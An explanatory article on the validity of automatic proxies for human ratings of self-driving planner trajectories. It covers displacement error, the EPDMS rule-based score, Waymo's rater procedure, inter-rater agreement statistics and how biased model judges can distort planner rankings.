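# Validity of model-based proxies for human rater preferences in evaluating autonomous driving

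## Candidate trajectories, human raters and the models that replace them

The planner in a self-driving car is the model that determines where the car goes. It produces trajectories, which are lists of the car's positions at fixed times over the next few seconds. To find out whether a new planner improves on the old one, developers have to grade these trajectories, and for difficult scenes they can ask people to do it. Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a proxy, an automatic procedure (often a trained model) whose scores or choices replace a person's. A proxy is valid to the extent that its scores or choices support the conclusions developers draw from them.

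In an example scene, a delivery truck has stopped on a two-lane street and fills most of the right-hand lane. A car approaching from behind at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) can get past only by leaving its lane for a few seconds. Three candidate trajectories for the next four seconds are braking and waiting, moving left to straddle the centre line and passing at the same speed, and driving straight into the back of the truck.

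A human rater isn't needed to reject a trajectory that crashes. Choosing between waiting behind a stopped truck and passing it is harder, because the answer depends on more than the shape of the path. If the truck's hazard lights are on and someone is unloading boxes, a car that waits blocks the street for no good reason. If the truck is queuing at a red light, passing it is rude and possibly dangerous. In many scenes both choices are fine, and two careful drivers would choose differently.

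A recording of the drive doesn't settle the matter either, because it only shows what one driver did once, and this is the main reason for asking people. For *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of rare driving situations from the robotaxi company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had raters score three different trajectories per scene from 0 to 10. In one scene, much like the one with the truck, the top-rated trajectory nudges to the right past a bus.

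### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In open-loop evaluation, the planner receives recorded camera images and proposes a trajectory, which does not affect the images it receives next. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives in simulation. If it pulls out to pass a truck, its next images are from the middle of the road, and an oncoming car may have to brake.

Closed-loop testing is closer to what developers care about, but it takes a lot of computation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) counts 80 planner calls for a single eight-second scene in nuPlan, a simulator that takes its scenes from recorded traffic. Someone also has to build the simulated world, and if it is unrealistic, the results will be too. Open-loop tests use real recordings and run in parallel. They also suit human raters, who can look at a recorded scene with a fixed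 path drawn into it.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests often rank planners differently. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons. Open-loop tests put the planner only in situations that a human driver got into. They often penalise valid alternatives to what that driver did. They typically lack feedback from other road users. And closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and of the software that turns a path into steering and braking. For the truck, the first reason probably matters most, because an open-loop test that starts behind the truck doesn't show what the planner would do if a van appeared when it was halfway past. Another survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators for similar reasons.

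For the second version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, Cao and colleagues built a test that falls between open-loop evaluation and closed-loop simulation. Before any planner runs, they render extra camera views from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. The planner then plans again from those positions, and the ones closest to where its first plan ended count most. This tests recovery from small deviations with an average of 13 planner calls per scene, compared with 80 for closed-loop simulation.

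### Four kinds of proxy

The oldest and simplest kind of proxy measures the distance to a recorded drive. Average displacement error (ADE) is

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-p_t^{*}\rVert$$

where $p_t$ is the planned position at time step $t$, $p_t^{*}$ is the position in the recording, and $T$ is the number of steps. Lower is better. Suppose the recorded driver passed the truck at a steady 5 metres per second, shifting about 2 metres to the left, and compare positions every half second for four seconds. A candidate that brakes evenly and stops after 5 metres has an ADE of about 7 metres. The candidate that drives into the truck differs from the recording only sideways, so its ADE is at most about 2 metres. Ranking by ADE puts the crash well ahead of the wait.

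Rule-based scores repair that particular absurdity. The most common one in recent work is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which Cao and colleagues use in NAVSIM. It runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{EPDMS}=f_{NC}\,f_{DAC}\,f_{DDC}\,f_{TLC}\cdot\frac{5f_{TTC}+5f_{EP}+2f_{LK}+2f_{HC}+2f_{EC}}{16}$$

Each $f$ is the candidate's result on one sub-score, but if the recorded human driver got 0 on that sub-score in the same scene, $f$ is set to 1 and the candidate is not penalized. The four sub-scores in front multiply a weighted average of the other five, so a zero on any of the four makes the whole score zero. The definitions below come from the supplement by Cao and colleagues and, for the parts of EPDMS carried over from its predecessor PDMS, from *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024).

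| Sub-score | Role | What it checks | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | multiplies | The car hits nothing through its own fault, for example a stationary object or anything in front of it | 1; 0.5 for one collision with a static object such as a traffic cone; otherwise 0 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | multiplies | All four corners of the car stay on lanes, intersections or parking areas | 0 or 1 |
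| Driving direction (DDC) | multiplies | Distance covered in an oncoming lane within any one second, outside intersections | 1 below 2 m; 0.5 from 2 m to 6 m; 0 from 6 m |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | multiplies | No corner of the car enters the zone behind a red light | 0 or 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | weight 5 | At its current speed and heading, the car would hit nothing within 0.9 s | 0 or 1 |
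| Ego progress (EP) | weight 5 | Distance along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | weight 2 | The car is never more than 0.5 m off the lane centre for over 2 s at a stretch, outside intersections | 0 or 1 |
| History comfort (HC) | weight 2 | Acceleration, jerk and turning stay within human limits when the plan follows on from the last 1.5 s of real driving | 0 or 1 |
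| Extended comfort (EC) | weight 2 | Successive plans do not differ sharply in acceleration, jerk or turning | 0 or 1 |

The crash now scores 0, but the waiting car scores higher than the passing car. The passing car covers 5 metres on the wrong side of the road within a second, so its DDC is 0.5, and it is off-centre for more than two seconds, so its LK is 0. If it gets full marks on everything else, its score is 0.5 × 14/16, or 0.44, ignoring the exception for human drivers. The waiting car gets 11/16, or 0.69, even with no credit for progress.

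The exception is meant to fix cases like this one, but it only partly does. If the recorded driver passed the truck in the same way, the lane-keeping penalty is removed. The driving-direction penalty remains, because the human scored 0.5 on that measure and the exception applies only when the human scores 0. Passing now scores 0.5, still less than waiting. If the human had passed slightly faster, at 6 metres per second, both penalties would be removed and the same candidate would get a perfect 1. This jump from 0.5 to 1 is an unintended effect of the formula and doesn't reflect the quality of the candidate's driving.

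Cases like the truck also occur in recorded driving. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) applied EPDMS, in a form without the exception, to the recorded human drivers in the training and test portions of NAVSIM. The drivers had near-perfect results on collisions and drivable area, but averaged only 0.90 and 0.87, respectively, on lane keeping and 0.88 and 0.87 on progress. In the low-scoring scenes, the researchers often found people edging out of the lane or slowing down for good reason. Scores also depend on the version of EPDMS. In the version that Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* documents for its open-source driving software, the lane-keeping rule is suspended while a turn indicator is on, so a driver who signals before passing the truck loses no lane-keeping score.

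A third kind of proxy again measures distance, but from trajectories that human raters have scored. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a plan with three rated trajectories for the scene. If the plan is close enough to one of them, it receives that trajectory's rating. The three can include both waiting and passing. The drawback is that raters must score trajectories for every new scene.

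Model judges are supposed to replace human raters. Most are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Song and colleagues trained one to pick the better of two trajectories, while others output a score directly. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that VLMs are too imprecise about space to judge safety margins directly, so their model only decides which rules matter in the scene, and ordinary code then computes those rules. In the truck example, such a judge ought to drop the lane-keeping rule but keep the collision check.

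### A chain of substitutions

What developers want is good driving. They can't measure that directly, so they substitute a rater's opinion of the driving. Opinions exist only for the trajectories that somebody rated, so they substitute a score computed from the ratings. And where no ratings exist at all, they substitute a model's guess at what a rater would have thought. (ADE and EPDMS take a shortcut around the rater and lean on rules and the recorded driver instead.)

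Even a careful rater can misjudge how good a trajectory is. Xu and colleagues' raters compared each candidate trajectory with what the other road users did in the recording. Suppose the real car waited for an oncoming cyclist. A rater judging a candidate that passes instead of waiting has to imagine what the cyclist would have done, and may get it wrong.

A score computed from ratings can differ from the rater's opinion. For example, a plan that passes half a metre closer to a truck than the one the rater liked may receive the same rating, even though the car could hit the truck and lose a mirror.

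A model can make errors of its own when predicting raters' preferences, and it can also predict them correctly for bad reasons. For example, a model that always chose the trajectory that went further along the road would agree with raters in every scene where they favoured progress.

Scores can become invalid even when the driving stays the same. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) describes a numerical fault in NAVSIM's simulation step that made even the replayed human driver break rules. Because NAVSIM excuses failures that the human replay shares, the planners' failures were excused too. A planner that ignored all other road users scored 79.6, against 74.0 for the human replay. Removing the fault changed these scores to 13.3 and 88.9.

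Showing that a model's scores match raters' opinions, or that those opinions match good driving, doesn't establish that the model's scores match good driving. If a model's scores correlate at 0.7 with raters' opinions, and those opinions correlate at 0.7 with good driving, the correlation between the model's scores and good driving could still be zero. Evaluators have to compare the model's scores with driving quality directly, or at least show that both correlations are much higher than 0.7.

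### Three uses for a proxy

How accurate a proxy must be depends on its use, and ranking planners requires the least accuracy. Developers average the score over many scenes, so random errors cancel out, and a bias that affects all planners equally doesn't change their order. For this use, there is decent evidence for the rule-based scores, at least when they are compared with closed-loop simulation. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a single-stage EPDMS and nuPlan's closed-loop score. Adding the extra rendered views raised it to 0.89. ADE had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score.

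*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results and reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and closed-loop driving, over only eight planners. It reports −0.36 for displacement error over seven planners, but the seven pairs of figures it prints give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither displacement-error value differs reliably from zero. Despite the 0.90 correlation, some planners ranked differently on PDMS and in closed loop. SafeDrive had the best safety sub-scores but came third on PDMS and fifth in closed loop, apparently because it drove too slowly.

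Neither study applies to the truck, however. PDMS has no lane-keeping rule, and Cao and colleagues left lane keeping out of their comparison because nuPlan does not support it in closed loop. The studies also did not compare the scores with raters' opinions.

A score that ranks planners tolerably well can still be close to useless for finding the bad moments in a drive. That task is harder because the proxy has to be right about individual scenes, and bad scenes are the minority. Sun and colleagues had human annotators label short clips of human driving as reasonable or unreasonable. They tested EPDMS on 1,083 of these clips, of which 23.3% were unreasonable. With a cut-off at 0.7, EPDMS classified 66.9% correctly, whereas calling every clip reasonable would have been correct for 76.7%. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random reasonable clip above a random unreasonable one, was 57.7%,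 compared with 50% for guessing. The test was harsh because they deliberately collected scenes in which human drivers scored badly on the rules, but those are also the scenes where someone would want help judging the driving.

A proxy needs to be most accurate when it supplies training labels, because a planner that learns from it also learns its mistakes, including errors that would have averaged out in a ranking. Training on proxy scores is already common. *LaWanle* (2026) names Hydra-MDP and DrivoR as planners that learn from rule-based trajectory scores, and AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 as planners that use such scores as rewards. Model judges can also learn errors from their training labels. Of the 4,564 pairs in Song and colleagues' training set, 2,626 were labelled by a fixed rule that the human driver's trajectory wins, and the other 1,938 by GPT-5, so their judge learned partly from another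 model's judgments.

The exception for human drivers is sensible for evaluation but can produce misleading training labels. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) examines a published set of NAVSIM labels in which every candidate in a scene passes any sub-score that the recorded driver failed. In the truck scene, a trajectory that drifts across the centre line for no reason therefore gets the same lane-keeping label as one that goes around the truck. Further training on labels made without the exception improved a planner's lane keeping in the affected scenes but made its successive plans less consistent with each other. The planner's overall EPDMS, also computed without the exception, did not reflect the difference.

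## How human ratings of driving are collected and how far raters agree

Checking a proxy against human ratings makes sense only if the ratings are worth matching, which depends on how they were collected and whether a second person would have given the same ones. Waymo has described its rating procedure for WOD-E2E in some detail, but the evidence on agreement between raters comes from other datasets.

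### From a recorded drive to three scores

WOD-E2E contains 4,021 recorded segments of 20 seconds each, some driven by people and some by Waymo's software. Xu and colleagues selected them by filtering driving logs with hand-written rules and a multimodal language model, and human reviewers then removed any that weren't rare. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic filter kept 0.1% of the distance and the reviewers kept about 30% of that. Raters therefore mostly see unusual situations, such as roadworks, debris, animals on the road, cyclists losing control and cars cutting in, and very little ordinary driving.

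A rater first watches the whole segment and works out the right driving decision. The rater then marks the critical moment, the frame where the candidate trajectories will start, and notes the reason for choosing it. Raters should pick the earliest frame in which the cameras show the event, but the car should also have begun to respond by then, for example by starting to brake, which can require a later frame. Xu and colleagues say that this avoids a bias from the car's earlier motion. It may also give a planner tested from that frame a hint, because the planner receives the car's last four seconds of movement, which can include the start of the original response.

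Next, a motion-prediction model such as Wayformer generates up to 64 trajectories from the critical moment, using detected objects, the map and predictions of what other road users will do. Software sorts the trajectories into groups by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then samples from the groups, typically taking the leftmost, middle and rightmost trajectories. This usually leaves fewer than 12.

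From this sample the raters choose three. One has to be a good way of handling the scene, while the other two should do something different and may be worse. Each of the three starts with 10 points, and the rater takes points off under five headings, which Xu and colleagues set out in their supplement:

| Heading | What costs points | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, near-misses and other unsafe conditions | 2 |
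| Legality | Breaking traffic law, including the rules around emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding late to events | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Needless lane changes, hesitation, overreacting to distant or irrelevant road users | 1 |

Deductions are cumulative, and a rater may take off more points for a trajectory with several faults to reflect their combined severity.

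### Scoring one trajectory

Suppose the delivery truck from the earlier example has its hazard lights on, someone is unloading it, and the oncoming lane is empty. In one candidate trajectory, the car starts 15 metres behind the truck at 5 metres per second. It holds that speed for 2.2 seconds, brakes hard, stops one metre short of the bumper and stays there.

The rater deducts 2 points for the late reaction, 1 for the sudden braking and 1 for waiting behind a stationary truck, which leaves a score of 6. A stop one metre from the bumper may or may not count as a near-miss. If the rater thinks it does, they deduct another 2 points for safety and the score falls to 4, or lower if they also use the discretionary deduction. Two careful people could apply the same rubric to the same trajectory and give scores 2 or more points apart.

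The rubric also penalizes single serious faults surprisingly lightly. Taken literally, a trajectory whose only fault is a collision loses 2 points and scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and then drives too slowly. In practice, a collision will usually come with a late reaction or a broken traffic law, and raters presumably use their discretion freely in such cases. The listed deductions total only 8 points if each heading counts once, so scores of 0 and 1, at the end of the scale that matters most for safety, require discretionary deductions, which have no fixed values.

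Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory. That threshold doesn't follow from the deductions either, since a trajectory with two major infractions can still score 6.

### What the procedure builds into the labels

Waymo's tool lets raters step through the full 20 seconds of the recording, so they know what happened after the critical moment. Xu and colleagues call this crucial for an informed decision, and it clearly helps raters spot collisions. But a planner doesn't have this information at the critical moment.

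Suppose a candidate swings wide around the truck in case somebody steps out from behind it. If nobody does, the rater may take off a point for overreacting to an irrelevant road user, even though the same path looks like excellent driving when somebody does step out. Yet the two scenes can be identical when the planner has to decide. People who know an outcome tend to judge it to have been more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

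A model judge given only the images up to the critical moment can't reproduce the part of a human rating that depends on later events, and arguably shouldn't. A judge that is also given the later images could match the raters better without being any better at judging driving decisions. Xu and colleagues don't measure how much the preview changes the scores. One way to find out would be to hide the later part of the recording from half of the raters.

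The raters' choice of three trajectories also affects the labels. A rater who has just picked a trajectory as the good one is unlikely to give it a 3, so the top score partly reflects the selection. Consistent with this, the best-rated trajectory in a scene never scores below 6 in the published distribution, while the third-ranked one often does. Xu and colleagues describe the separation as deliberate, since it gives them a clear range of good and bad references. But it probably also makes the best of the three easier to identify than the best of the original dozen, several of which may be nearly equivalent. A proxy's agreement rate on the three could therefore overstate how well it predicts rater preferences.

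Another rule is that at least one trajectory per scene must score higher than 6, although the lowest top score that Xu and colleagues report is exactly 6. The rule is clearly meant to give every scene an acceptable reference, without which the scene is useless for evaluation. But the scenes were chosen because they are unusual, and the trajectory generator may sometimes fail to produce anything good. A rater then has to score generously or give up on the scene, and Xu and colleagues don't explain which. If raters score generously, a 7 can mean that a trajectory is decent in one scene and only that it is the least bad option in another.

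Neither the November 2025 version of Waymo's paper nor its supplement reports how far raters agreed or how many people scored each scene. On its challenge page, Waymo describes each trajectory as having "a rater's score", which suggests but doesn't confirm that one person scored it. Without this information, when a proxy disagrees with a rating, outsiders can't tell whether the proxy is wrong or a second rater would have disagreed in the same way. The same problem affects the preference labels of Song and colleagues, whose human annotations came from a single driving researcher.

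### How often people disagree about driving

For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 65 annotators pairs of simulated drives through the same scene and asked which was more reasonable. The annotators, who worked through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and to pass a test of easy comparisons. They cast 40,560 votes on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 votes per pair.

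The table below sorts the pairs by the size of the majority. The last column gives the accuracy of a random forest (a standard statistical classifier) that Helou and colleagues trained to predict the crowd's preference from violations of 14 driving rules.

| Annotators in the majority | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% | 65.2% |
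| 70–80% | 325 | 19% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 45% | 93.3% |

So people nearly all agreed on a little under half of the pairs, and on 39% of them at least one annotator in five dissented. It is possible to work out roughly how often two annotators would agree with each other. If a share $p$ of people prefers one drive, two people picked at random make the same choice with probability

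$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

The average over all pairs is between 69% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. The exact figure depends on where each pair falls within its band.

Individual raters agree with the majority more often than with one another. When raters split 80–20, a random rater agrees with the majority 80% of the time but with another random rater only 68% of the time. In Helou and colleagues' data, the median rater matched the consensus label on 84.1% of pairs. A proxy that always gave the majority's answer would therefore agree with individual raters more often than they agree with each other, but this would not make it a better judge of driving than the majority.

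The random forest matched the consensus on 82.3% of pairs, close to the median annotator's rate. As the table shows, its errors were concentrated in pairs that annotators disagreed on. The overall agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many such pairs a dataset contains, and Helou and colleagues deliberately included pairs of varying difficulty. Their scenes were also simpler than Waymo's, with sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

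Some of the votes are directly relevant to the truck. In one pair, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in one option and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. All 14 annotators preferred the option where it strayed. They split 11 to 3 on another pair, where one option left more room on the left and the other left more on the right, and the three in the minority were not clearly wrong.

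Other disagreements may have more to do with what annotators could see. When one drive hit a vehicle and the other hit a pedestrian, 29 of 34 annotators chose the drive that hit the vehicle. The other five may have had unusual values, but Helou and colleagues warn that their graphics didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people seven pairs of trajectories as simplified overhead animations. Everyone rejected the trajectory that hit a car and the one that drove along a walkway, and 20 of 21 rejected the one that hit a pedestrian. But when one trajectory hit a cyclist, 7 of the 20 people who answered chose it. Pohl and colleagues think the cyclist was hard to make out. Two pairs had no safety violations but ended at different distances from the target,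 and the vote in each was 15 to 6. Some participants apparently preferred a simple straight path to one that got closer to the target.

The survey tested a scoring script that ranks trajectories by collisions and walkway violations, then by distance to the target, then by path length. The script agreed with 124 of 146 votes (84.9%), compared with 50% expected from random guessing. It picked the majority's choice in all seven pairs, so the remaining 15% is disagreement among the participants, and no method that gives one answer per pair could have done better on these votes. However, seven pairs are very few, and random guessing would match the majority in all seven about once in 128 attempts.

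Part of the disagreement between raters may come from differences in how they drive. *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) recorded 465 people driving 115 vehicle models and trained machine-learning models to recognise whether two stretches of driving came from the same person. The trained models still picked up differences between drivers after the researchers matched the stretches for vehicle model, type of situation and speed. This does not establish that people rate driving according to how they drive themselves, but someone who always keeps a long gap is unlikely to be happy with a candidate that tailgates.

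Agreement is also limited when people describe a car's movement instead of saying which drive they prefer. In *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns* (2017), annotators labelled the driving patterns in recorded car trajectories. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 44%. It rose to about 60% after the researchers merged annotations in two rounds, so the higher figure reflects the merging more than agreement between people working independently.

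Outside driving, *STRIDE* (Ni, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,750 annotations from 50 people on 350 questions about the movement of pedestrian crowds, such as how fast people would typically walk in a given scene. Two annotators gave the same answer 66% of the time, and each annotator agreed with the benchmark's answers, which a language model had written, 80% of the time. This gap is about what one would expect if the model's answers were usually close to the majority view.

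Ni and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.698, which measures agreement beyond chance among several annotators. Because alpha corrects for chance, it can't exceed the raw agreement of 0.66 if both figures cover the same answers and any two different answers count as full disagreement. Perhaps the alpha gives partial credit for near-misses, or the two figures come from different subsets. The paper's breakdown by type of crowd gives different overall values, 76.6% agreement and an alpha of 0.702. It seems safest to conclude that two annotators agreed on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the questions, and not to rely on the alpha.

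### What to do with close calls

One response to disagreement is to ask raters an easier question. Sun and colleagues asked annotators only whether the driving was reasonable, and had them add a short written justification. This avoids the arithmetic of Waymo's rubric and records the annotators' reasons. But if waiting behind the truck and passing it are both reasonable, a yes-or-no label can't show which one people prefer.

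Researchers can also remove pairs without a clear preference. Sun and colleagues did this before testing their judge on Song and colleagues' trajectory pairs, which left 862. In many of the ambiguous pairs, both trajectories were safe and differed only in some detail, such as whether the car crept forward or stood still. It's reasonable not to penalise a judge for its choice on such pairs, but the result is then little guide to its accuracy in scenes where people are divided, which also occur in daily use. Researchers can instead keep every pair, collect several votes on each and report accuracy by the size of the majority, as Helou and colleagues did.

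### Beliefs about the car

A rater's opinion of a trajectory can also depend on what the rater thinks of the car. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this in an experiment with simulated driving. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's preferences.)

They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the law, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of drives, stating which they preferred and how confident they were. All the drives were legal. Both drives in a pair followed the same route for the same length of time, but one saved time and the other left more margin for error. In one pair,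 for example, the car either successfully overtook a slow vehicle or stayed behind it, which is close to the choice in the truck scene.

The researchers recruited 259 people and kept 146, excluding those who failed checks such as one that required strongly preferring a normal drive to one that ran a red light. They then made the groups equal, with 46 people each. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

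People who had watched a video of the car crashing leaned more towards the cautious drives than people who had watched it do well (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person who saw the crash would lean more towards the cautious drives than a randomly chosen person who saw the car do well about two times in three. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either group.

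This is decent evidence that beliefs matter, but it doesn't support a precise estimate of how much. Before the final balancing, the analysis had already excluded 44% of the people recruited. It also excluded all answers given with less than the highest confidence. This confidence filter is more worrying because the videos could have affected confidence as well as preferences. If the crash made some people less sure of their answers, the filter would have changed which answers counted in that group. But the participants watched only one short video, and raters who have followed a company's cars for years or read about its accidents may hold much firmer beliefs.

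Whether such beliefs are a defect depends on how the ratings are used. The car's skill shouldn't matter when raters judge how good a given path would be, because the path already shows the car getting safely back into its lane. Skill does matter in training, because a planner that learns to prefer overtaking will have to do it in new situations, perhaps badly. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with artificial labels on a small grid with a cliff. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 on average with labels that accounted for its random moves, and −8.5 with labels based on a perfect agent. But the best labels didn't always match the agent's real ability. For an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, labels based on a perfect agent led to a higher score, 3.1 compared with 1.5.

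Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current system's behavior before they rate. For evaluation, it would at least help to record what raters have seen, because two teams could score the same trajectories differently if one had watched an earlier, worse version of the planner.

### Watching a drive and riding in the car

The raters in these studies watched videos or animations, or looked at paths in a visualization tool, without feeling the car's motion. Helou and colleagues caution that comfort and speed are difficult to judge from a simulation. Their annotators still seem to have cared about comfort, because their votes led the researchers to conclude that a comfort rule should be added to the original 14.

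The difficulty is probably greater for Waymo's raters. They have real camera images, but these show what the recorded car did. A candidate that brakes harder than the recorded car appears only as a plotted path, so the rater has to infer the jolt from how the positions change over time. In the worked example, the trajectory that stops behind the truck slows from 5 metres per second to zero within 3 metres, a deceleration of about 4 metres per second squared. A passenger would almost certainly notice this, but on a screen it appears as a few positions plotted closer together. The rubric deducts one point for it if the rater notices.

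Passengers would be better placed to rate the braking, but they wouldn't necessarily be better raters overall. A passenger looking at a phone feels every stop but may not see the car pass a cyclist with half a metre to spare.

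## How much agreement a proxy needs

Song and colleagues report that their model judge chose the same trajectory as the human label in 76% of pairs. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a fixed rule or a second rater would match the label on the same pairs. The rule might have matched it in 50% of them or in 70%, and the second rater in 95% or only 76%. The judge's disagreements with the label may also be scattered at random or nearly all favour one kind of driving, and that difference can matter more than the percentage.

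### Ways of measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the proxy's choice matches the human label. Suppose a rater watches 100 clips of cars approaching stopped delivery trucks and calls 90 reasonable and 10 unreasonable. The proxy calls 14 clips unreasonable, including 6 of the rater's 10. They agree on the 6 clips that both called unreasonable and the 82 that both called reasonable, so the agreement rate is 88%.

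A trivial baseline that calls every clip reasonable matches the rater on 90 clips. Its agreement rate is higher than the judge's, even though the judge found 6 of the 10 bad clips and the baseline found none.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_e$ is the agreement expected if the rater and the judge each kept their overall proportions but assigned labels at random. The rater calls 90% of the clips reasonable and the judge 86%, so $p_e$ = 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.788. The judge's kappa is then 0.43, and the fixed rule's is 0.

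When a judge chooses between two options and each is right half the time, chance agreement is 50% however often the judge picks each one. Kappa then simplifies to $2a-1$, where $a$ is the agreement rate, so 76% agreement gives a kappa of 0.52. For pairs of trajectories, developers can balance the right answers this way by showing the two in random order.

Kappa still depends on the mix of cases. If the judge in the example rated 50 reasonable and 50 unreasonable clips and made errors at the same rates, its agreement rate would fall from 88% to 76%, but its kappa would rise from 0.43 to 0.51.

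Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. The researcher decides how much a given difference counts. Suppose one rater scores passing the truck 9, waiting 6 and crashing 1, and another gives 8, 7 and 2. If any difference counts as full disagreement, alpha is 0, because no two scores match. If disagreement grows with the square of the difference, alpha is 0.95. An alpha for 0-to-10 ratings is therefore close to meaningless unless the paper states how it treats near-misses.

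Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. If a judge ranks five trajectories in the same order as a rater but swaps the top two, ρ is 0.9. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.9, though only a swap at the top changes which trajectory ranks first. A judge that scores every trajectory three points too high still gets a ρ of 1, so a high rank correlation is no evidence that a cut-off such as "6 is safe" means the same for the judge as for the rater.

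The human ceiling is how often two raters agree. If two raters choose between waiting and passing in 100 scenes and agree on 76, a judge that agrees with each of them on 76 does as well as a second rater would. In Helou and colleagues' crowd, two annotators would have agreed on roughly 69% to 82% of pairs, so 76% would be respectable there. The word "ceiling" is a little misleading, because a judge that always gave the majority's answer would exceed it. If the judge is scored on its agreement with a majority vote, that score should be compared with how often a single rater matches the majority.

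### When the judge's errors are random

Suppose raters would prefer planner A's trajectory in 55% of scenes and planner B's in the other 45%. A judge is right 76% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with which planner produced which trajectory. The judge then prefers A in

$$0.55\times0.76+0.45\times0.24=52.6\%$$

of scenes. Planner A still comes out ahead, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 5 points to 2.6, which is the true lead multiplied by the judge's kappa.

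A smaller lead takes more scenes to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

scenes, where $p$ is the share that A appears to win. The required number grows with the inverse square of kappa:

| Judge's agreement rate | Kappa | Share A appears to win | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
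| 100% | 1.0 | 55.0% | 780 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 54.0% | 1,200 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 53.0% | 2,200 |
| 76% | 0.52 | 52.6% | 2,900 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 52.0% | 4,900 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 51.0% | 19,600 |

So under this assumption a judge with 76% agreement is usable, because running 2,900 scenes through a model is likely to cost much less than having people rate 780. Even a judge with 60% agreement would be usable for a company with enough recordings, but the scenes would have to be independent of one another, and several thousand frames from a dozen drives would not be.

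### When the errors favour one planner

Now suppose the judge wrongly picks B in 30% of the scenes that A should win, and wrongly picks A in only 18% of the scenes that B should win. It is still right 75% of the time. But it now prefers A in

$$0.55\times0.70+0.45\times0.18=46.6\%$$

of scenes, and the ranking reverses.

Write $e_A$ for the judge's error rate in scenes that A should win and $e_B$ for its error rate in scenes that B should win. If A's true share of wins is $p$, its apparent lead over an even split is

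$$(p-\tfrac12)(1-e_A-e_B)+\tfrac12(e_B-e_A)$$

The true lead adds 2.6 points here, much as before, but the gap between the error rates subtracts 6 points regardless of how good the planners are. The judge would score the two planners as equal only if A truly won 61.5% of the scenes. At this overall error rate, a gap of just over 5 points between $e_A$ and $e_B$ is enough to cancel a true 55–45 advantage.

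Adding scenes would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. With 2,900 scenes, B's false lead would be 3.7 standard errors from zero.

Such a gap could easily arise. If B drives more assertively and the judge favours trajectories that get further along the road, the judge will pick B in some scenes where raters would have preferred A for holding back. This bias can't be detected from the overall agreement rate, so a developer has to calculate the judge's error rate separately for the scenes each planner should win. Distinguishing error rates of 30% and 18% with the same 80% chance of success takes about 200 human-labelled scenes of each kind, or 400 in all. That is about half of the 780 needed to compare the planners without a judge, and the result may not apply to planner C.

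### Tests for replacing a rater

None of these measures has a set threshold at which a judge is good enough. For language-model judges in general, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a yes-or-no test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It checks whether the judge agrees with a group of human annotators about as well as a member of the group does.

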